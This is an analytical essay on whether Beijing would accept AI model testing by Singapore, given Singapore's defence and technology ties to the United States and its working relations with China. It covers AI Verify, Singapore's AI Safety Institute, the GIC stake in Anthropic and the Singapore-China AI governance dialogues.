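# Whether China would accept AI testing by Singapore, a security partner of the United States

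## What Singapore tests, and what it would mean for China to accept the results

AI testing means running set tasks, attacks or checks on an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. A tester might give a chatbot thousands of exam questions and count the mistakes, or spend a week trying to prompt it into helping with a cyberattack. Companies test their own products before they sell them. Governments now test AI systems too, because a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable ones (usually called frontier models), and a failure in one can do damage far from its maker's home country.

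Singapore has run a public AI testing programme since 2022. Its government wants to stay open to technology from both China and the United States. *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong describes the country as an open system that AI firms from anywhere can plug into. Singapore is also US-aligned, which here means that it cooperates with the United States on defence and technology but has no mutual defence treaty with it. Would Beijing and Washington accept a technical judgment about AI from such a country?

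No agreement between the United States and China gives Singapore the job of testing AI. The two governments' efforts to set up a dialogue on AI were still at an early stage in late September, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). The evidence on whether China would accept Singapore's tests is therefore indirect, and comes from what Singapore has tested so far, what China has let outsiders see, and how the two powers treat Singapore in other matters.

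### Why two rivals might want a third country to do it

An ordinary auditor examines records, samples transactions and tests controls. In *MOS Jasmin Lau's Speech at KPMG Singapore's Launch*, Lau, a Singapore minister of state, told a room of accountants that AI systems are different and asked how anyone can audit them. Part of the difficulty is that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training process set, rather than an engineer. An auditor can learn rather little from paperwork about such a system, so somebody has to run it, and that requires access.

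At present the developers have most of that access. Wong told a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026 that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A bank in Singapore may be able to accept this, but it is harder for two rival governments, since neither has much reason to trust the other's companies on a matter of security.

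The United States and China could test each other's systems, but a serious test may require access to an unreleased model or to one with its safeguards switched off. A rival would want the same access to copy or attack the model. A list of a system's weaknesses also helps an attacker about as much as it helps the engineers fixing them.

A third-party tester, which is neither the system's developer nor a party to the dispute its results bear on, might offer a way around this. The tester would see the model, report an agreed finding to both governments and keep the rest to itself. Both sides would have to consider the tester competent and trust it not to pass what it learns to the other. Few people would doubt Singapore's competence at ordinary software testing, but as a security partner of the United States, it would find it harder to convince China that it would keep what it learns to itself.

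Smaller countries have their own reason to want such testers. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told a scientific meeting in May 2026 that much of the world's advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and countries. She warned that states may come to depend on systems they neither control nor can fully inspect, and that when something goes wrong, their policymakers may have little idea how those systems work (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

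### What Singapore has built

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital and media industries, is responsible for most of the programme. Its best-known product is AI Verify, a voluntary governance testing framework with an open-source software toolkit. According to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*, the agency released AI Verify for an international pilot in May 2022 and opened the code to everyone in 2023. More than 50 companies joined the pilot, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. The framework covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability and human agency.

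A company that uses AI Verify completes process checks and technical tests. In the process checks, its staff answer set questions about how they built and run the system, and cite documents as evidence, such as records of who may override the system's decisions or where the training data came from. In the technical tests, software runs the model on data and measures the results. It might compare error rates between men and women, or alter the inputs slightly and measure how much the outputs change. The company ends up with a report but no licence, and no law requires it to show the report to anyone.

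Companies that use AI Verify usually test their own systems on their own machines. A Chinese developer could therefore run the toolkit without any official in Singapore seeing its model, and Beijing could allow this without accepting any testing by Singapore.

Testing by outsiders is a newer part of the programme. IMDA runs a "sandbox" with the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body it set up to develop testing tools. In the sandbox, companies that build or deploy generative AI applications (those that produce text, images or the like) can have specialist firms test those applications. IMDA says one aim is to inform eventual technical standards for such testing. In the May speech, Teo also announced a scheme to accredit testers from outside government. It is meant to set standards for testers, because companies that deploy AI want to know which ones they can trust. A tester can be independent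 of both the developer and the Singapore government and still look partial to Beijing.

Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, describes it as a national organisation that tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks. The institute comes closest of all these bodies to what a US-China arrangement would need, because it examines the models and their dangers, whereas AI Verify deals with how a company governs a product.

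Seven of the foundation's nine premier members in July 2025 were American technology companies (AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce). The other two were IMDA itself and the testing firm Resaro. Premier members were a small part of the foundation, which also had more than 180 general members. At that time IMDA presented AI Verify as consistent with standards from the EU, the United States and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and did not mention Chinese standards. AI Verify has since added a mapping, or table of corresponding items, to a Chinese framework (November 2026), alongside its mapping to an American one (2023).

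Four foreign bodies will matter as counterparts:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US standards agency, and publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), to which the 2023 mapping refers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, evaluates AI models for the US government.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute under China's industry ministry.
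- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services in China.

Outsiders can easily confuse the last two. CAICT does research and can cooperate with foreigners on technical matters, but a Chinese company must satisfy the CAC before it opens a chatbot to the public.

### Checking a product and checking a promise

Nearly everything Singapore has published on AI testing concerns products and their users. In late 2024, for example, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise, in which participants try to provoke a system into misbehaving. More than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes, in English and regional languages, in four language models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. None of the four came from a Chinese company. Companies that make such products generally want the tester to find faults,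 but a state being checked for compliance with an agreement might try to mislead the tester. If two governments agreed not to deploy systems above some level of hacking ability, the tester would have to establish that the model it examined was the one in use, and that no stronger model was running at a site it had not visited. Skill at testing products carries over in part to verifying such agreements, but Singapore has published little that bears on verification.

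### Four degrees of acceptance

"Would China accept it?" can mean at least four things, which differ in who has to act and how much Beijing stakes on the result. The examples in the table are invented. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Degree | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Beijing does not object when Singapore tests Chinese models that anyone can obtain. | Singapore's institute downloads an open-weight model from Alibaba and publishes its failures, and Beijing lets the matter pass. |
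| Participation | Chinese developers give Singapore models or access for testing. | DeepSeek sends the institute a new model a month before releasing it. |
| Recognition | Chinese regulators treat a Singapore test result as valid for their own purposes. | The CAC takes a Singapore report in place of part of the safety assessment it requires before a chatbot opens to the Chinese public. |
| Reliance | Beijing rests a security decision on a Singapore finding, about an American system or its own. | Beijing holds back a model with strong hacking abilities because Singapore has found that an American company is holding back a similar one. |

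Good news about one of these is only weak evidence of good news about the next, for a different reason in each case.

The first form of acceptance is toleration. Once a developer has put a model's parameters on the internet, Beijing has no practical way to stop a laboratory in Singapore from testing it, and a protest would only draw attention to the findings. Staying silent requires nothing of Beijing, and would not show whether it trusted Singapore or had not noticed the tests.

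Participation requires a company to act, but its reasons may be commercial and tell us little about the Chinese state's position. A Chinese developer that hopes to sell to banks in Singapore would submit to whatever test those banks wanted, and would probably do the same in Frankfurt. The developer also chooses what to hand over, so if Beijing doesn't object, it may only be because officials saw nothing secret in that material.

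Recognition is a bigger step, because the regulator stops repeating the test itself. Even so, governments accept foreign laboratory reports on electrical goods from countries they would never trust with a military secret. The regulator can still retest the product and has authority over the company that sells it, so a mistake can be corrected.

If Beijing relied on Singapore's tests, it would have none of these reassurances. It would be acting on a finding about a system that it could not examine for itself, controlled by a rival with a motive to cheat, and if the finding were wrong, it might learn this too late. A long record of recognised chatbot tests would somewhat improve Singapore's reputation for competence. But Beijing would need to know whether Singapore could withstand American pressure over a result that Washington disliked, and the record would be much weaker evidence of that.

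The degrees are not strictly nested. Beijing could in principle rely on a Singapore report about an American model while forbidding Chinese developers to hand over anything. Washington seems unlikely to agree to such a one-sided bargain, but the possibility means that a Chinese refusal at a lower degree would not entirely rule out acceptance at a higher one. The same four degrees apply to the United States, with American developers and regulators in place of Chinese ones.

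### What Singapore has proposed

Singapore's ministers made several proposals for international AI rules in the autumn of 2026. The broadest came from the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, in Singapore's national statement to the UN General Assembly on 26 September. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) sums up the message as a need for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies, and instead asked governments to explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention, like the one on climate change, is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detail for later. Balakrishnan also called for rigorous testing before deployment and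 limits on what autonomous systems may do, and said the rules should be as recognisable in Beijing or Moscow as traffic lights are.

The speech was less definite about the new institution. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan wanted a body to do for AI some of what existing organisations do in setting common technical standards, and that he gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. The telecommunication union gets countries to agree on technical standards and radio frequencies so that their networks work together, and it does not inspect anybody. The IAEA also sets standards, but it is best known for sending inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material. A body like the telecommunication union would suit the product testing that Singapore already does, while one like the IAEA would have to check promises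 and would need the access to do so.

Prime Minister Wong went further towards inspection on 12 October, at a conference held by the Singapore bank DBS. Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* that Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time. According to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026), Wong acknowledged that a binding global framework may be realistic only over time, and in the meantime urged independent governing boards and mandatory audits for companies that develop frontier models.

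Other proposals require less trust. At the leaders' meeting of 28 October, hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to share, and small groups of interested states would lead the work. Nobody would have to open a model to a foreign laboratory. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, had made a similar case a month earlier at the FutureChina Global Forum. He said that countries with different rules can still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

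In September, Singapore signed a declaration with the European Commission and 21 other countries that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments. The UN secretary-general asked in November for a framework on AI risks within a year and suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

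In the press reports of these speeches, no minister proposed Singapore as the tester of American and Chinese systems. A global watchdog like the one Wong described would take that role away from any single country, though Singapore could supply some of the laboratories and staff it would need. Teo came closest to offering this role for Singapore in the May speech, naming real-world testing in complex urban environments among the things that small countries can contribute.

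Whether either power would want that contribution is in dispute. There are four main answers:

- Beijing would refuse, because Singapore's defence and technology ties to the United States make its judgments suspect on anything that touches security.
- Beijing would accept, at least in part, because it already works with Singapore on many practical matters and has few better candidates.
- Washington would be the harder party to satisfy, because American officials would worry about what China might learn or gain through a tester that stays open to both sides.
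- The arrangement matters more than the country, because well-designed rules on access, staffing and the checking of results could make even a partial tester's findings credible.

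## The case that China would refuse: Singapore's ties to the United States

The argument that Beijing would turn Singapore down has three premises:

1. Singapore depends on the United States for its defence and for advanced technology.
2. That dependence gives Washington leverage over Singapore's officials, or access to what they learn.
3. Beijing will not let a state in that position judge Chinese AI systems or vouch for American ones.

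Public documents establish most of the first premise. The second is much harder to prove, but Beijing could act on it without proof. A Chinese official who sees even a modest chance that a test report will reach Washington has a reason to refuse, so China could reject Singapore's testers even if they were honest.

### The defence agreements

In November 1990 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and Dan Quayle, the US vice president, signed a memorandum that lets American forces use Singapore's military facilities for transit and logistics. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2019) from MINDEF, Singapore's defence ministry, a 1998 addendum extended the arrangement to Changi Naval Base. The two governments renewed the memorandum for 15 years in 2005 and again in September 2019, this time until 2035, the *Fact Sheet* adds. One maritime observer told Sim, a reporter for the *South China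 Morning Post*, that China would probably view the 2019 renewal with some trepidation.

The relationship has grown well beyond the use of bases. Under the Strategic Framework Agreement of 2005, the United States recognised Singapore as a "Major Security Cooperation Partner". A Defence Cooperation Agreement of the same year covered military, policy and technology matters, and the two sides expanded it in 2015 to include biosecurity and cyber defence. Cyber defence probably matters most for AI testing, because a laboratory that examines the strongest models learns how they find and exploit software flaws. Singapore's defence ministry already has an agreement to cooperate with the Pentagon on cyber defence.

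American forces make heavy use of their access to Singapore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Singapore Relations*, the US Navy keeps a logistics command there, and Changi is one of the few facilities in the world that can take an American aircraft carrier. American P-8 Poseidon aircraft stationed in Singapore have patrolled the South China Sea. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the P-8, which the press often calls a spy plane, is also a potent submarine hunter, and that this will matter more as China sends missile submarines into nearby waters. Those submarines carry part of China's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese security official deciding whether to trust Singapore will know that American aircraft flying from Singapore can search for them.

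Singapore also buys many of its most advanced weapons from the United States. In January 2020 the Pentagon agency that handles foreign arms sales announced approval for Singapore to buy up to 12 F-35B fighters for an estimated US$2.75 billion (DSCA 2020). By early 2026 Singapore had 20 F-35s on order, with the first due later that year, and its active government-to-government purchases from the United States totaled US$8.38 billion, according to the Guyana Inquirer's *US approves $2.3bn sale of torpedoes, air defences, aircraft to Singapore*. The US$2.3 billion sale includes P-8 maritime patrol aircraft. F-35s need American parts and software for as long as they fly, so buying them ties Singapore to the United States for decades.

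Singapore is also too small for much of the flying its air force has to practise, so it keeps fighters at an air base in Idaho and Apache helicopters in Arizona. MINDEF's *Singapore and US Sign Agreement for Fighter Training Detachment in Guam* records a further arrangement on the American island of Guam, made soon after the 2019 renewal.

Singapore and the United States have no mutual defence treaty, so neither has promised to fight for the other. Brookings (2016) notes that Singapore has publicly insisted on this point. The Strategist's *Singapore and the US* adds that in 2003 Singapore reportedly turned down an American offer of "Major Non-NATO Ally" status, which Thailand and the Philippines accepted. Without a treaty, Singapore is freer than Japan or Australia to stay out of an American war with China. The lack of a treaty does less to reassure Beijing about information sharing, because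 the details of the 2005 framework agreement are secret and Chinese officials cannot check what Singapore has agreed to share.

### The technology ties

Serious cooperation on AI testing began in October 2023, when the two governments held their first Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies in Washington. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), from MDDI, the Singapore ministry that oversees IMDA, reports that they announced a bilateral AI Governance Group and joint research on AI safety and security, in addition to the mapping between AI Verify and the NIST framework. The research includes testing, validation and certification, the methods that a third-party tester would use.

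Singapore is also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, some of which Singapore has helped lead. The network can't easily be called an arm of American defence policy, since its founders include Kenya and France, but Singapore's testers have formed working habits and friendships there with American, British and Japanese colleagues.

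Pax Silica is easier for Beijing to read as hostile. It is a State Department initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. Singapore and six other countries (Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed its declaration in Washington in December 2025, and MDDI (2025) immediately stressed that the text is non-binding. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mildly worded, with commitments to mutual prosperity, technological progress and economic security. But one stated purpose of the initiative is to reduce "coercive dependencies", and Simanjuntak (2026), in a brief for the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks China is obviously the coercer. By June 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, of which only Singapore and the Philippines were from Southeast Asia.

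When a member of parliament asked in January what the government was contributing to Pax Silica, MDDI (2026) described talks on business opportunities in manufacturing and AI infrastructure and listed no contribution. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* mentions one benefit for signatories, a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. Simanjuntak reads Singapore's signature as a hedge, an easy way for a country with an American-leaning defence policy and a Chinese-leaning economy to avoid overcommitting to China. The same brief cites a 2026 regional survey in which 66.3% of Singaporean respondents would choose China over the United States if they had to pick one. This reading of Singapore's motives seems right to me, but Beijing can see only the signature.

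Beijing has complained about Pax Silica, but its known complaints were not aimed at Singapore. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, asked about the first summit, attacked Taiwan's ruling party for taking part and the United States for giving it a platform. When reporters learned in August 2026 of an American plan to make partners choose sides, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology.

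That plan could make Singapore's position harder. Taipei Times (2026) carried a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter warning Pax Silica's members and other partners that they cannot also belong to initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft names no rival initiative, but China had launched one a month earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes the founding of this group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), whose first members include Russia and Brazil. Singapore has been invited to join, and MDDI (2026) told Parliament in September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China, and that one-to-one comparisons between such groups were not very meaningful. Beijing would have a fresh reason to believe the second premise if Singapore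 turned WAICO down soon after receiving such a letter, but the premise would look much weaker if Singapore joined.

### The Anthropic agreement and GIC's stake

Singapore's links with American AI companies bear more directly on testing. In June 2026, Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft on AI safety and security, under which the two would explore ways to test frontier models (Lee 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October it signed another with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models (Koh 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The exchanges are to cover testing standards and incident response (Telecompaper, *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*).

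The agreement gives Singapore less access than a serious tester would want. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply to the company's cyber verification programme, as organisations anywhere can. With only this access, a tester can examine the models Anthropic sells but could not tell Beijing about those it is holding back. Beijing would need that information to rely on Singapore's testing, which is the most demanding kind of acceptance.

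Singapore also owns part of Anthropic through GIC, its sovereign wealth fund. GIC first invested in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*, reports that GIC is now one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to stay invested after the company's stock-market listing in November. GIC also uses its global network to help Anthropic expand.

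This is a conflict of interest for a tester by the standard accountants apply to themselves. An auditor generally may not own shares in a client, however honest the auditor is, because a bad report would cost the auditor money. If GIC held 1% of Anthropic, for example, the holding would be worth about US$15 billion at the offer price, which valued the company at about US$1.5 trillion. If a Singapore laboratory then published an alarming report on a Claude model and the shares fell by a tenth, the country's reserves would lose about US$1.5 billion. Part of the expected return on those reserves goes into the government's annual budget.

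Singapore could respond that the people who test models do not manage its reserves, since GIC is a separate company and the AI Safety Institute is at a university. That separation makes crude interference less likely. But government ministers sit on GIC's board and the same government pays for much of the testing, so an evaluator would not need to be told which result the government would prefer.

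Singapore's stake in Anthropic is a narrower problem than its defence ties, however. The stake gives Singapore a reason to go easy on Anthropic and perhaps to be hard on its competitors, including OpenAI and Google. Those American companies could object to Singapore as a tester for the same reason a Chinese company could. Singapore could deal with much of the problem by publishing the size of the holding and leaving tests of Anthropic's models to someone else, but it has no comparable way to set aside its agreements with the Pentagon.

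### The quarrels of 2016

The best evidence for the third premise, about what Beijing would do, dates from 2016. In July of that year, an international tribunal in The Hague ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China had refused to take part in the case, and it rejected the ruling. Singapore has no claim in those waters, but its foreign ministry urged all parties to respect legal and diplomatic processes. On a visit to Washington, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong called the ruling a strong statement of international law.

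In September the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, accused Singapore of pressing for a mention of the ruling at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Venezuela. Singapore's ambassador in Beijing, Stanley Loh, wrote to the editor, Hu Xijin, to deny it, but Hu stood by the story.

China's treatment of the tribunal may be a better guide to how it would respond to AI testing by Singapore than its treatment of Singapore itself. Chinese officials argued that the panel was partial because a Japanese judge, Shunji Yanai, had appointed four of the five arbitrators. None of the five was Japanese, and Yanai had to make the appointments partly because China declined to choose anyone. China attacked the finding by questioning who had set up the panel, and it could attack an unwelcome AI test the same way. Singapore's security ties to the United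 States would give it more grounds to allege bias than Yanai's nationality did.

The second quarrel began in November 2016, when customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of Singapore's Terrex armoured vehicles, which a commercial ship was carrying home from a training exercise in Taiwan. China's foreign ministry protested against military exchanges with Taiwan and told Singapore to respect the one-China principle. Hong Kong released the vehicles two months later. Lee did not attend Beijing's Belt and Road summit in May 2017, which many observers took as a further sign of China's displeasure, but he held talks with President Xi Jinping in Beijing that September. Singapore had kept both its position on the ruling and its agreements with the United States.

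When accused of partiality, Singapore replies that it backs principles and does not take sides. The foreign ministry repeated this to Parliament in February 2026, adding that Singapore will sometimes have to say no to great powers, courteously but firmly (MFA, 2026). Singapore's record gives this some support, including its 1983 vote at the United Nations to deplore the American invasion of Grenada. But a principle can favour one party in a dispute. Respect for legal process favoured the Philippines in 2016, and Beijing did not much care whether Singapore had reached its position on principle.

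Neither quarrel is a close match for AI testing. The Terrex affair was about Taiwan more than the United States, and both quarrels touched on sovereignty, where Beijing is least willing to hear from outsiders. A report that a Chinese chatbot gives bad medical advice would not raise that issue. Singapore could still revive the old dispute by accident, for example with a test of factual accuracy that marked a Chinese model down for its answers on Taiwan or the South China Sea.

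### Does Washington steer Singapore's findings?

There is no public evidence that the United States influences Singapore's AI testing. Singapore is not known to have softened a report at American request, or to have published results on an American model that were consistently more lenient than those of other laboratories. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Washington has had little reason to interfere. Singapore's published product tests, such as the 2024 search for cultural stereotypes, have had little to do with national security.

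American influence is easier to find earlier in the testing process. Since 2023 the two governments have planned joint research on how to test, and American companies decide which of their models Singapore can test and when. A tester can report every result honestly and still have a partial picture if one side helped write the tests and controls access to its models. This is a weaker charge than steering, and Singapore could answer it by also working on testing methods with Chinese institutions.

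Washington can apply pressure. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Simanjuntak notes that the cutoff came without warning and that India, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration in February, then asked for assurances against a repeat. Later that month the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026). Washington has since lifted the restriction, but a laboratory that depends on American models could still lose access to them suddenly. Singapore also needs American chips. Yew (2026), in *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, reports that Prime Minister Wong, while in Beijing in November, was confident of getting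 them because of Singapore's strong ties with the United States.

This leverage has limits. The US Navy would struggle to replace Changi, so Washington also has something to lose in a quarrel. Singapore has also gone against American interests in technology at least once this year, by not objecting when China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore, for US$2 billion. A government controlled by Washington would probably have objected. Singapore's national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had broken no local law and that Singapore respects the security concerns of both powers, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

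There is more evidence for the other half of the second premise, that Washington might learn what Singapore learns. The two countries' defence ministries cooperate on cyber defence, and Oxford Analytica, a consultancy, expected Singapore to share more intelligence with the United States and other traditional partners, even as it ruled out a formal alliance. In 2013 Australian newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that Singapore's intelligence service had helped Western agencies tap undersea cables. None of this shows that a test report on a Chinese model would reach an American agency. But Beijing would be judging a risk, and governments often do that without proof. The United States shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its telecommunications networks largely because of what Chinese law could compel it to do, and never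 published proof that Huawei had used its equipment to spy on Americans.

The case for refusal is strongest when a test involves secrets. Beijing would have good reason to keep an unreleased Chinese model, or a list of its weaknesses, away from a laboratory in Singapore. It would also have good reason to doubt Singapore's assurances about an American model that Washington wanted to protect. The case is much weaker for models that anyone can download, since Washington can download them too, and for ordinary product tests whose results the developer plans to publish.

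## The case that China would accept: Singapore's working ties with Beijing

China and Singapore established diplomatic relations in October 1990. Six weeks later, Singapore signed the memorandum that opened its military facilities to American forces. Beijing has therefore known about Singapore's American ties for almost as long as the two countries have had formal relations, and they have done a great deal of business anyway. China is Singapore's largest partner for trade in goods, and Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, according to MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025). Those who expect Beijing to accept Singapore's AI tests can grant nearly all of the case for refusal and still argue that Beijing weighed the American ties long ago and decided it could tolerate them.

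Singapore's defence ties with China give this view some support. Four weeks after Singapore renewed its memorandum with the United States in September 2019, its defence minister went to Beijing and signed a broader defence agreement with China that provided for larger joint exercises and regular talks between ministers. Those exercises are small compared with Singapore's exercises with the United States, and no Chinese aircraft patrol from Singapore's bases. Still, Beijing would probably not have invited Singaporean troops to train in China if it saw Singapore as an American outpost.

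China's invitation to join WAICO was still open nine months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

One reason Beijing would be so accommodating is that Singapore is useful, and has to be. A country report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) argues that Singapore's security depends on its relevance to the world economy as a financial and trading hub, and quotes the phrase "must trade with all to survive". Singapore therefore has a strong reason to keep its word to China. If Beijing found out that Singapore had passed a Chinese developer's secrets to Washington, Singapore could lose Chinese business well outside AI. However, this threat only deters leaks that Beijing would discover. It may also be weaker than it seems, because the 2013 press reports that Singapore had helped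 tap undersea cables did little visible harm to its relations with China.

Singapore is also predictable. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described its approach to China and the United States as consistent and honest, according to The Star's *Singapore will be useful to all global partners* (2025). Beijing disliked what Singapore said about the South China Sea in 2016, but could not have been very surprised by it. In May 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Balakrishnan that their countries differ in size but are both factors of stability in the world, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026).

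Beijing even trusted Singapore to host the November 2015 meeting between Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, which was the first between leaders of the two sides since 1949. The plan stayed secret until a few days beforehand, which is decent evidence that Singapore has the discretion a tester needs. But neither man asked Singapore to say who was right. A tester has to produce findings, and some will eventually be embarrassing. Most of the diplomatic record on AI is limited in the same way, because it shows that China is willing to talk in Singapore or with Singapore but not that it would let Singapore judge it.

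### What the two governments have said about AI

Singapore and China began official talks on AI governance on 27 June 2024 in Beijing, at the first Singapore-China Digital Policy Dialogue. Tan Kiat How, then a senior minister of state for communications in Singapore, led it with Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration. One of its two work groups dealt with AI governance. According to MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024), the two sides agreed to improve their understanding of each other's governance frameworks and to encourage companies and research institutions to learn from each other.

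The second dialogue, in Chongqing on 28 September 2025, dealt less with governance. Participants discussed AI mainly as a way to make logistics and trade cheaper, and Singapore described its national AI strategy. Most of the results MDDI lists concern data and paperwork, such as a guide to both countries' data rules and trials of electronic trade documents with several Chinese cities. The list includes no joint testing from the 2024 work group.

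Contacts became much more frequent in November 2026. On 18 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) met IMDA in Beijing to discuss AI governance. The CAC's two-sentence notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026), lists three subjects: policy, standards and practice in AI governance; AI safety and risk; and international cooperation. The officials, who were heads of departments, agreed to deepen their cooperation. The notice's word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so it is hard to tell whether they discussed faulty chatbots, cyberattacks or both.

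This meeting is more directly relevant to testing than anything Xi or Li said that week, because the CAC would probably have to agree before China recognised a Singapore test result. CAC officials now know the people at IMDA and something about how they work. But the notice does not mention testing, and an agreement to deepen cooperation commits the CAC to very little.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Xi in Shenzhen on 20 November. Xi said that the two countries should be "sincere friends who trust each other" and produce signature results in the digital economy, green development and AI, according to People's Daily's *Xi says China, Singapore should strengthen strategic communication, enhance coordination* (2026). Wong restated Singapore's one-China policy and its opposition to Taiwanese independence. Chinese leaders also use the language of trust with American allies. On the same day,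 People's Daily ran a headline that Xi wanted China and Australia, a treaty ally of the United States, to be "mutually trusted partners".

After Wong's talks with Premier Li Qiang in Beijing the next day, Singapore's foreign ministry said that the leaders had discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety and governance. It said they had also welcomed a new mapping between the AI governance frameworks of IMDA and CAICT, the Chinese research institute (Yew 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). The Chinese account (Sun 2026, *李强同新加坡总理黄循财会谈*) lists AI among the fields for cooperation, next to clean energy, transport links and finance, but mentions neither the need for coordination nor the mapping.

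Official summaries leave out a lot, so the omission may mean only that an editor in Beijing had other priorities. But if China were preparing to give Singapore's judgments on AI some official weight, it could easily have signaled this in a summary of the premier's talks. The Chinese text describes AI as an industry in which the two countries can do more business, while Singapore's describes it partly as a danger they should manage together.

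The week's contacts ended in Singapore, where Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told Wong on 22 November that China was willing to deepen cooperation in areas such as AI and green development. Wong said he looked forward to the same (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Ding and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, chaired the Joint Council for Bilateral Cooperation, the highest regular forum between the two governments. It produced 29 agreements and other outcomes, up from 27 in 2025 and 25 in 2024 (Lim, *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum*, 2026).

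The outcomes that officials and reporters described in any detail deal with trade, health and food rather than AI. They include a renewed memorandum on trade in services and a public health agreement, while a link between the two countries' fast payment systems is still under discussion. *Singapore, China ink 29 new deals at JCBC* (Lim, 2026) also reports moves to import poultry, pork and eggs from the Chinese province of Hainan. The official summary in Xinhua's *China to expand cooperation with Singapore in technology, digital economy, AI* (2026) mentions outcomes in "emerging and frontier areas", which could cover AI, but gives no details. Ding and Gan both named AI as a field for more cooperation, but neither mentioned testing it.

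Regular meetings make it easier for officials to propose a joint test, but they do not show that China would accept one, because China also discusses AI with closer American partners. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing in May at which China and Britain agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI governance. Britain is a NATO member and shares intelligence with Washington far more closely than Singapore does, and few people would expect China to give Britain its models to test.

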